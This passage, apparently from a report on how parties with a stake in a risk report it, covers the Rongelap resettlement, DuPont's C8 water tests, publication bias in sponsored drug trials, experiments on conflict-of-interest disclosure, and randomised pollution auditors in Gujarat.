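Some islanders came to believe that they were the subjects of a secret experiment. The Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, cites the government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which found no evidence for this in 1995. But the AEC still had a conflict of interest, because it had contaminated Rongelap, declared it habitable, appointed the doctors and gained data from the islanders' return. A reasonable islander would have wanted to know about this conflict even if every official was acting in good faith, so it was material information, as the doctor's research interest was in John Moore's case.

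The islanders could check almost nothing they were told about the risk. They had no instruments, the only doctors who knew their histories worked for the AEC, and the United States governed their country. Refusing to return meant continued exile. Proper consent would have required exposure estimates that included food, a doctor of their own, and a tolerable alternative to going back. In 1985 they left again, on a Greenpeace ship. The *Marshall Islands Chronology* attributes the move to fear of contamination. Outside checks came only after they had left. The Rongelap Reassessment Project's *Preliminary Report* (1988) went to a congressional committee, and the National Research Council's *Radiological Assessments for the Resettlement of Rongelap* (1994) followed an agreement between the two governments.

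### DuPont's water tests

DuPont began using perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which it called C8, in 1951 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 1961 its toxicologists knew that related compounds enlarged the livers of rats. In 1981 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont it had seen eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then looked at seven births to women who worked with C8 and found that two of the babies had eye or facial defects. The company moved women out of those jobs. It also found C8 in the umbilical cord blood of one baby, so it knew the chemical could pass from mother to child.

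In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from communities on both sides of the river and found C8 in it, but the company did not tell residents. In 1991 it set its own drinking water guideline of one part per billion, and its tests found more than that in one local supply. Customers of the Lubeck water district in West Virginia learned about the chemical from a letter in the autumn of 2000. By then a lawyer, Rob Bilott, was suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died, and was obtaining the company's internal documents.

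Households could not have discovered this alone. C8 has no colour or taste at such concentrations, few laboratories could measure it, and people do not order tests for chemicals they have never heard of. Families did not need detailed knowledge of toxicology to decide whether to accept the risk. An honest letter in 1984 could have told them that the water contained C8, that C8 harmed animals at higher doses, and that nobody knew what it did to people over decades, and they could then have bought bottled water.

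DuPont had kept silent for more than twenty years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of breaking the law by withholding the cord-blood result and the water tests. In December 2005, without admitting wrongdoing, the company agreed to pay \$10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, and to spend \$6.25 million on environmental projects. Together, the two sums equalled about three days of DuPont's profits that year.

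A class action by the water drinkers achieved more, ending in a settlement that a court approved in 2005. DuPont agreed to fund water filters and to pay \$70 million, which the residents' lawyers spent largely on a health survey. The two sides agreed on three epidemiologists to serve as the C8 Science Panel. If the panel found a "probable link" between C8 and a disease, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not, DuPont could not dispute in their lawsuits that C8 can cause that disease. If the panel found no probable link, the residents could not sue over that disease.

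About 69,000 people gave blood and answered questions in 2005 and 2006, and each received \$400. The panel reported in 2011 and 2012. It found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many others, including type 2 diabetes and birth defects, which had worried DuPont in 1981. DuPont and its spin-off Chemours paid about \$671 million in 2017 to settle about 3,550 lawsuits.

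The panel met most of the conditions for a good intermediary, because both sides had chosen it, it could publish what it liked, and its findings bound the company. But those findings came about 28 years after DuPont found C8 in the tap water. They could still help people get compensation and medical checks, but they were too late to help people decide whether to drink the water.

### What the officials said in their defence

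Officials in Nevada had three main excuses, and the dates test each of them.

The government appealed first to national security. In 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, and in 1950 war broke out in Korea. Testing in Nevada was quicker and cheaper than in the Pacific, and the President approved every series. In this report's terms, the nation's elected leaders had a fair claim to collective authorisation for the tests themselves, but not for silence about fallout. Jenkins found that the most useful advice was never secret, since a standard government handbook explained in 1950 that soap and water removed radioactive dust. Christensen found that some AEC officials also wanted to discourage lawsuits because they thought the tests were too important for courts or public opinion to obstruct.

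The fear of panic has some basis, since in 1953 the AEC faced angry questions after it stopped traffic and washed cars while announcing that the fallout was harmless. But the AEC's own evidence from 1957 contradicted that fear. Monitors gave radiation badges to the whole town of Alamo, Nevada, about 300 people, and reported that perhaps 99% cooperated. Only a dozen or so refused. That January, four years after the heaviest fallout, the AEC had written in a memo that officials "cannot again avoid realistic discussion of the hazard".

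The most persuasive of the three defences appeals to the science of the day. Nobody could have told a mother in St. George her child's chance of thyroid cancer, and experts still disagree by a factor of nearly 19 about the national total. According to the Public Health Service letter of 1962, in 1953 "no one was looking at the internal exposure picture". That was true of the monitors around St. George, but the AEC's Hanford laboratory had been measuring the effects of radioactive iodine on sheep since 1949. By 1952 its scientists had seen the damaged lambs and observed that an unborn lamb's thyroid might hold two to three times as much iodine as its mother's. Within a year the monitors around St. George decided not to sample the milk.

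Officials could also say, with some justification, that they had published a great deal. Two days after the Harry test, the Iron County Record (1953), a newspaper in southern Utah, printed part of an official's talk on how fallout spreads and how the AEC monitored it. In *Background Information on Nevada Nuclear Tests* (1957), the Nevada Test Organization, which ran the tests, cited the "large volume of official information" it had released. The problem was how the official booklets dealt with leukaemia. The 1955 booklet did not mention it, and the 1957 booklet linked it only to high levels of radiation, while repeatedly describing fallout as low.

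DuPont had a duty to report evidence of substantial risk, whether or not it proved harm, and the decision about how much doubt to accept belonged to the families who drank the water. The company therefore could not justify not reporting it by arguing that the concentrations were small and harm to people was unproven. That argument has some support, since in 1984 nobody had shown that C8 caused disease in the people who drank it, and the panel's verdict on birth defects suggests that some early alarms were false.

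### Why three scandals are not a sample

We can't infer from these histories how often risk-imposers hide what they know. All three cases became public, and lawsuits or congressional hearings produced records of each. Suppose 1,000 companies each know of a hazard in their products. If 500 of them conceal it and outsiders discover one concealment in 50, ten cases will become known. The same number will become known if only 50 companies conceal the hazard and outsiders discover one in five.

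Honest risk-imposers are missing for a different reason. A factory that found a chemical in the local wells, wrote to every household and paid for filters would probably leave only a few letters in a county archive. No judge would review its files, and nobody would write a book about it. We therefore cannot compare DuPont with similar companies that warned people, or say how much of its conduct was due to the profit at stake and how much to particular managers.

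Even within a single case, the record is incomplete. In the sheep case, court staff had destroyed the stenographer's notes of the 1956 trial, and two of the veterinarians had died. Christensen and Seth read much the same file and disagreed about whether it showed fraud. Lawyers chose most of the surviving material to support an argument, and a sentence that looks damning in a judgment may have been one of several opinions in the original folder.

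Case histories also cannot show what people would have done if they had known the risks. Some residents of St. George might have stayed for patriotic reasons, and some of the Rongelapese might have gone home anyway. To find out how having a stake in the result usually affects what gets reported, researchers have to collect studies without first knowing which ones ended in scandal.

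## Statistical studies of research controlled by sponsors

Drug trials are better suited to statistical study than any other research that an interested party controls. Manufacturers have paid for thousands of them, many address the same question about the same drug, and for some drugs there is a complete list of trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and say in advance how it will measure success. It later submits the results and the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. Anyone who obtains the FDA's reviews can compare what the company found with what doctors read in journals.

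### The regulator's file and the journals

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they needed paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, meaning that the drug had beaten the placebo on the measure chosen beforehand. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) looked positive.

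| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The 11 failed trials that were published as successes are harder to detect than the 22 that were never published. Each article presented some favourable result as if it were the main one. Two articles reported the planned main measure as a secondary result and nine omitted it, so a reader who had only the article could not have known that the trial had failed.

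Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the full FDA file and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The journals reported a larger effect for each of the 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. In the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04.

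The drugs still beat the placebo on the full record. If results follow a bell curve, the full record's effect size of 0.31 means that a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on the placebo about 59% of the time. The published effect size of 0.41 raises that to about 61%, a small exaggeration of the average benefit. But a doctor who believes that nearly every trial succeeded will recommend the drug with more confidence than one who knows that about half did, and a patient weighing the side effects would want to know how many succeeded.

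Turner and colleagues could not tell from the FDA's file whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Researchers with no product to sell also prefer to publish successes. Robert Rosenthal, Turner's co-author, had named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, according to *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009).

The same habits affect the reporting of harm, which matters more to someone deciding whether to accept a danger. The James Lind Library describes a study by Chan and colleagues, who compared 274 trial protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s with the reports that followed. Investigators were less likely to publicly report significant harms when the rates of those harms were higher, though they denied suppressing anything.

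### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, 15 of 30, with 13,747 patients in all. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported 7 of the other 15 (47%) in line with the FDA's judgment, up from 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

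Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, but journals had published only the two positive ones. This is like the taxi driver describing his clean landings and leaving out the crashes. In the company's favour, none of the five missing trials tested a dose that the FDA unambiguously approved. When Turner and colleagues counted only those doses, the inflation fell to about zero for vilazodone and for the four drugs together. But the FDA chooses approved doses partly based on which ones succeed, so this narrower comparison excludes many of the failures by design.

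A single article combined two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine. The combined result was statistically significant only because the analysis handled patients who had dropped out with a different method from the planned one. The article did report the two separate failures, starting on the fifth page of its results. Turner and colleagues found no such problems for the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013.

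### Why well-run trials still favour their sponsors

To learn whether sponsorship affects results, researchers have to compare company-sponsored trials with other trials. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical evidence. The update included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

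| Outcome in sponsored studies | Risk ratio against other studies | 95% interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefit favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harm favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The figure for harm comes from only four papers, and its confidence interval is wide enough that sponsors could be making their drugs look much safer, or somewhat less safe, than other researchers do.

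Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored trials were badly run, and found no difference from other trials in how investigators assigned patients to groups, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which stops patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Similarly, in an earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, none of the 13 studies that examined methods reported that company trials were of poorer quality, yet the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in those trials.

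Standard checks assess whether a trial answered its question fairly, but a sponsor can get a favourable answer by choosing the question. Lundh told ScienceNordic that companies may test a new drug against an old one that is no longer the standard treatment, or against a lower dose of a rival drug. Suppose a new drug and an old drug each help 50% of patients, but the old one helps only 40% at half the dose. A flawless trial with 500 patients in each group would find the new drug significantly better about 89% of the time against the half dose, and about 2.5% of the time against the full dose. Checks on randomisation and blinding would not distinguish the two trials.

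Checking a published article cannot reveal a trial that nobody published. Turner and colleagues noted in 2008 that researchers had many statistical tests for selective reporting, but none was known to detect it or rule it out reliably. The surest evidence is outside the article, in a protocol or a regulator's file. A careful reader can still see when an article's conclusions don't match its results. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83), so readers can correct for some of the bias by ignoring the conclusions.

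Cochrane's reviewers have argued about whether to count company funding itself as a source of bias. Slides from a debate on the question (Cochrane, 2013) attributed the bias mainly to choice of comparator, selective outcomes and missing trials. On that view, reviewers should check for those faults rather than mark down every company-funded trial. Lisa Bero, one of Lundh's co-authors, complained to Medical Xpress (2017) that no validated tool took sponsorship into account. Her complaint is fair as long as reviewers can't detect those faults directly.

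Sponsors might also get better results for an innocent reason, because a company pays for trials of drugs it expects to succeed, while a public agency may prefer questions that are still open. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reports that Effexor, made by Wyeth, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three others. These trials are too few to prove much by themselves, since chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 12% of the time. Across all of Oostrom's data, differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain the gap, but publication bias was important, and she thinks registering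 trials in advance may help.

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found practically the same effect sizes in cardiovascular trials with and without company funding. However, only 12% of its trials had no company funding, so it could easily have missed a difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Data from only five of its 409 trials were available to others.

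### Declaring the outcome in advance

Registration addresses the problem earlier, by requiring investigators to state what they will measure before they know the result. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American public agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were on the public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

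An investigator who may choose the outcome afterwards has several chances to succeed. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on each of ten independent measures, the chance that it does so on at least one is

$$1-0.975^{10}\approx 0.22.$$

Kaplan and Irvin found signs that this freedom had affected the earlier results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the investigators had been free to put that measure first, they could have claimed success in 48% of the later trials, not far below the earlier 57%.

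Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall in positive results after 2000. They rejected the idea that later trials tested drugs against stronger alternatives, because about the same share used a placebo. Journals' preference for positive results would have pushed the figures the other way. A shortage of promising new drugs seemed an unlikely cause, since regulators had already approved all of the treatments. Better ordinary care could explain part of the fall, because a new drug adds less when patients are already doing well. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing the trials.

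The fall in the success rate after 2000 remains when Kaplan and Irvin's trials are sorted by outcome. Sorting matters because many of the early successes concerned blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, roughly 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. Registration remains a good candidate for the cause, though Kaplan and Irvin did not claim to have shown it. Because no trials after 2000 were unregistered, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at the time.

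These were public trials, so they don't show how registration affects a company acting alone. Companies did, however, give money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those 23 found no benefit. Company support evidently did not guarantee favorable results when a public agency oversaw the trial and the investigators had named their outcome in advance.

### Whether sponsors obey the rules

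Joel Lexchin, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, told CMAJ when its previous edition appeared that a decade of reforms, including registries, "haven't made any difference". The newer antidepressant figures suggest some improvement, as do five other studies that Turner and colleagues cite. They think new rules probably played a major part, although lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of the improvement without them.

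How quickly companies responded depended on what they stood to lose. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results. According to Turner and colleagues, by January 2022 regulators had yet to collect more than \$5 billion in fines accrued under that law. Many journals that support the editors' policy still published trials registered late or not at all. Proper registration and reporting of depression treatment trials had improved but remained very low years after both became mandatory.

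Turner and colleagues recommend a stronger remedy, Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's question and methods and makes a preliminary decision on publication before anyone has the results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few of the major medical ones did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that authors describe exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Readers can use this disclosure to judge when to be suspicious, but they still lack the missing trials.

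### Dangers without a comparison file

The drug trials show that a company's interest in the result can distort the public record even when the trials are well run and no one commits fraud, much as the model of selected tests predicts. They also show that an interested party's evidence can still have value, since the antidepressants did beat the placebo.

The size of the distortion found in these studies does not carry over to catastrophic risks, so multiplying a company's estimate of a disaster by 1.27 would be meaningless. Turner and colleagues could measure a 32% distortion because the FDA had a list of trials with their planned outcomes. For most claims about a possible catastrophe, no regulator holds a complete list of the tests and calculations behind the claim, so nobody can count the missing ones. Researchers also cannot observe a catastrophe repeatedly, whereas a trial with 500 patients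 records 500 outcomes and another team can rerun it with different funding.

The distortion could well be larger where there is less data. A drug company can leave trials unpublished, but the ones it publishes still contain measurements of real patients. NASA's managers had few shuttle flights to constrain their estimate of the risk, which was a thousand times lower than their engineers' estimate. But one notorious case can't show how large the distortion is on average.

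Some of the tests behind a safety claim can be repeated even if the disaster cannot. An engineer can test 200 valves, and a software developer can run the same evaluation many times. If companies had to register such tests with a regulator before running them and file every result, outsiders could later compare the results with the published claims. They would still have no direct measurement of the chance of disaster, and the comparison might come late. The comparison for antidepressants came in 2008, twenty years after the FDA approved the first of the drugs.

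## Experiments on disclosure and on auditors

The drug studies relied on existing records, so they cannot establish for certain what made reporting improve. Experimenters can set the rules and randomly assign people to different ones. They have tested two common remedies for an interested party's influence: disclosing the interest to the audience, and changing who chooses, pays and checks the person who reports the facts.

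### Coins in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the disclosure of interests on 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, who played either advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between \$10 and \$30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down her own estimate. Estimators earned \$5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were more than \$5 out. There were six rounds, each with a different jar, and the researchers paid everyone for one of them.

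One group of advisers earned money on the same scale as the estimators. The others earned more the further the estimator overshot the true value. Some estimators paired with these conflicted advisers knew nothing about the arrangement. Others saw a bold note under the suggestion, which told them that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed. The jars held \$18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives these averages:

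| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | \$16.48 | \$20.16 | \$24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | \$15.62 | \$16.79 | \$16.95 |
| Estimator's figure | \$14.21 | \$16.81 | \$18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | \$5.25 | \$5.14 | \$6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | \$1.64 | \$1.59 | \$1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | \$1.69 | \$1.50 | \$1.86 |

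Disclosure added \$4 to advice that the conflict of interest had already inflated. Estimators who read the disclosure moved only about \$2.50 further from the advice than those who did not know about the conflict. Their errors therefore grew and their pay fell, while the advisers' pay rose. The increase in errors is statistically significant, but the changes in pay fall just short of significance.

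Estimators who read the note guessed \$18.14 on average, almost exactly the true average. Students in every group tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average guess towards the truth. The individual guesses of those who read the note were nonetheless further off than the guesses of those who didn't. An estimator who sensibly marked down a conflicted suggestion might have moved away from the right answer, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people can protect themselves.

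Cain and his colleagues fixed this problem in a second experiment, with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between \$175,000 and about \$200,000. Everyone saw a photograph and a description of each house, and advisers also saw its tax valuation and the sale prices of similar houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose their interest copied out the warning by hand. In both conflicted groups, the advisers privately thought the houses were worth about \$204,000. They suggested \$236,000 if the conflict was hidden and \$255,000 if they disclosed it. Estimators marked the advice down by about \$14,000 more after a disclosure, which did not make up for the extra \$19,000. Estimators who were told of the conflict earned 87 cents per house, compared with \$1.37 when it was hidden.

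Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about her conflict of interest, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

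Listeners correct too little partly because a number influences them even when they know they should ignore it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The researchers warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions. Jurors, who know that a plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award, may do no better. In a mock trial that Cain cites, the median award was \$15 million when the lawyer asked for \$15 million to \$50 million, and \$50 million when he asked for \$50 million to \$150 million.

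### Following advice one does not trust

Disclosure can also affect a listener who knows exactly what the choice involves. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which a stranger advised a "chooser" which of two lotteries to enter. Each lottery was a roll of a die for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people preferred it when nobody advised them. But most advisers could win something only if the chooser took lottery B. When the researchers required disclosure, the adviser wrote on the advice form that "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

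| What the researchers varied | People | Choosers who took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the adviser disclosed the conflict | 240 | 42% if hidden, 76% if disclosed |
| The same, with larger prizes | 124 | 30% if hidden, 75% if disclosed |
| Who disclosed it | 144 | 53% after a note from the researchers, 75% after the adviser's own disclosure |
| Whether the adviser knew about the note | 252 | 43% if she did not know, 60% if she did, 77% if she disclosed the conflict herself |
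| Whether choosers decided alone | 278 | Alone: 12% if hidden, 42% if disclosed. In front of the adviser: 21% if hidden; 71% if disclosed, falling to 41% when they could change their minds alone |
| The same as the first, but only the adviser knew one of the prizes | 132 | 55% if hidden, 82% if disclosed |

In the first experiment, choosers whose advisers recommended the worse lottery trusted that advice less when the adviser's conflict of interest was disclosed. On a five-point scale, they rated how far the adviser had put the chooser's interests first at 2.86, compared with 3.35 when the conflict was hidden. They also felt more uncomfortable rejecting the advice. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, in which the disclosure works like a request for a favour once both parties know what the adviser stands to gain.

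In the first experiment, choosers reported being less pleased with their choice after a disclosure and liking their advisers slightly less, which counts against the explanation that they took lottery B simply out of generosity, to let a stranger win something too. But even those who decided alone took the worse lottery far more often after a disclosure (42% against 12%), and some of them may have wanted to help. They were not completely free of the pressure either, because they knew that the adviser would learn of their decision days later, when a voucher did or did not arrive by e-mail.

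In five of the six experiments the choosers had the full list of prizes, so they understood what they were choosing, and the disclosure mainly affected how freely they chose. This matters for consent because Faden and Beauchamp's definition requires both understanding and a substantial absence of control by others. Embarrassment over a gift card would hardly invalidate anyone's consent, but a patient facing her own doctor may feel it more strongly. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four further experiments, three of them using medical scenarios, which found that people worry that refusing advice after a disclosure will signal distrust. A resident who reads a company's report at home feels much less of this pressure than a town councillor who meets its managers every month.

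The lottery experiments give weaker support to the finding that disclosure makes advisers more biased. Sah and colleagues compared hidden with disclosed conflicts in four of the six experiments, and disclosure did not significantly change how many advisers recommended the worse lottery in any of the four. Across them, about 79% of advisers recommended it whether or not the conflict was disclosed. The results may differ from those with the coin jars because advisers had to name A or B, so they could not exaggerate by degrees, and because most were already recommending the worse option.

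The first experiment still showed a sign of moral licensing. Advisers whose choosers took lottery B could then privately enter whichever lottery they liked. Of those who had disclosed their interest, 62% chose the better lottery for themselves, compared with 33% of those who had kept it hidden. Advisers with a hidden conflict may have been trying to persuade themselves that their advice was sound. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, 65% against 44%, and could have arisen by chance.

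### When disclosure helps

In a passage from their 2005 article, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, Cain and his co-authors deny that disclosure always helps advisers and hurts the people they advise. Cain expects disclosure to help people who deal with conflicted advisers repeatedly and know how much to discount their advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers.

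Disclosure works better under some conditions. According to Sah and colleagues, Church and Kuang (2009) found that it can reduce bias if the listener can punish the adviser, and Koch and Schmidt (2010) found the same when adviser and listener meet repeatedly and reputation matters. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such findings carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection is fair for medicine, where a doctor usually believes her own advice. But it also applies to the coin-jar experiments, where advisers knew they were inflating their figures, so we can learn little from either set of experiments about experts who are sincerely wrong.

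An unbiased second opinion helps people more than a warning alone. Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. In the house experiment, an estimator who read that her adviser wanted a high figure still had to guess whether to subtract \$10,000 or \$50,000. A second adviser with no stake would have shown her roughly how much. People exposed to a hazard have to make the same kind of guess if the only available estimate comes from the company that creates the hazard.

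Some readers take a conflict-of-interest disclosure as a sign of expertise, since a company presumably pays people who know its products. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosing a conflict could make a blogger more persuasive for this reason, but that the effect shrank when readers stopped to think about the disclosure.

Outside the laboratory, disclosure laws have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of American laws that make drug companies report their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors there prescribed fewer branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. It is unclear whether patients were better off, since they may have needed some of the cheap generics that doctors stopped prescribing. The federal law of 2012 hardly changed the average payment,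 and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who took less than \$100 and rose for those who took more.

In these experiments, the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, not the facts. If the note had given the true value of the coins, the estimators would have needed no advice, so the experiments give no reason to oppose making a company publish its test results. They also compare people who know of a conflict with people who have no reason to suspect one. Everyone already knows that a chemical company profits from its chemicals, so telling them again probably does little good or harm.

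### What people make of silence

The unravelling argument depends on the audience treating silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game to test whether people do this. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it. A receiver then had to act on the sender's disclosure or silence.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But they withheld more than it predicts, because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The researchers asked players what they expected the others to do. The senders' expectations were accurate on average, and senders who expected lenient receivers withheld more.

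In the earlier example of five plants with accident risks from 1% to 5% a year, suppose residents assume that a plant that doesn't disclose its risk has a 3.5% risk, not 5%. The companies at 4% and 5% then both stay silent. Their true average is 4.5%, so residents underestimate the risk of the two most dangerous plants by one percentage point on average.

Jin and colleagues found this leniency in receivers who got no repeated feedback. Receivers who keep learning what senders were hiding may become more suspicious. The students who valued coins did not improve after three rounds of feedback, but Cain thinks more rounds might have helped, and the two experiments measured different skills. Such feedback is easy to get about restaurants or used cars, but people who live near a plant that has never had an accident get none.

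### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor is supposed to correct for someone else's bias so that the audience doesn't have to, but the company under audit often hires the auditor. In 2001 the energy company Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the overstatement. Cain notes that by 2000 many accounting firms were earning more from consulting than from auditing. American regulators limited the consulting but otherwise relied heavily on disclosure, for example by making audit firms reveal what their clients paid them. Clients still chose and paid their auditors.

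Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a more direct remedy in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants stayed under this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent people to repeat some of the measurements (back-checking).

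Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Someone who saw only the audit reports might have been suspicious that so many plants passed so narrowly, but could not have told which reports were false. Knowing that the plants paid for the audits would not have helped the neighbours identify the false reports.

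The reform made auditors report more truthfully and greatly reduced the share of plants that were falsely reported as passing. The plants then cut their emissions. The experiment does not show why, but presumably they had less to gain from polluting once the regulator could see it. The fall in pollution is the stronger result, because it means people near these plants breathed cleaner air whether or not they read an audit report.

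The reform worked on several motives at once. Let $b$ be what the auditor gets from the plant for a false reading, let $R$ be the future fees he would lose by reporting honestly, and let $q$ be the chance that a back-check exposes a false reading, which would cost him $L$. If money is all he cares about, he lies when

$$b+R>qL.$$

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an auditor earns \$100 for a false reading, would lose \$1,000 in future fees for an honest one, and would lose \$2,000 if a false reading were exposed. Without back-checks, he lies. If back-checks expose one false reading in five, lying costs him \$400 on average, which is still less than the \$1,100 he gains. If random assignment and central payment remove the threat to his fees but nobody checks his readings, he still gains \$100 by lying. He reports honestly only if the reform both protects his fees and checks his readings.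 Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so comparing the two groups of plants cannot show how much each part contributed.

The Gujarat reform changed auditors' incentives to lie, whereas disclosure in the coin experiments left advisers' incentives in place, and listeners had to correct for them. Cain and his colleagues point out that disclosure may even benefit an interested party by reducing its legal liability and forestalling larger reforms. If a company discloses that it paid for its own safety assessment, and residents then underestimate the danger, the company can say that it warned them.

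### What a back-check needs

The Gujarat result is the most encouraging in this group, but it comes from one experiment in one Indian state, under conditions that may not hold for catastrophic risks. A back-checker could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with the auditor's, but no instrument can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Back-checks also work best when there are many competent auditors to choose from at random, and there may not be many for a new technology that few outsiders understand.

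The stakes in the laboratory were also small. No adviser in the coin experiment could gain more than \$5.50 from an estimator's mistake. Sah and colleagues found that larger prizes left the effect of disclosure intact, but the larger top prize was only \$50, compared with \$20. It would also be unethical to press people into accepting real danger for an experiment. With billions of dollars at stake, an interested party has far more reason to mislead, and also more to lose if it is caught.

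Outsiders can still back-check the tests behind a safety estimate, as long as they can repeat them. Suppose a company reports 200 test results and an independent checker reruns 20 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the 200 are false, the chance that she finds at least one is

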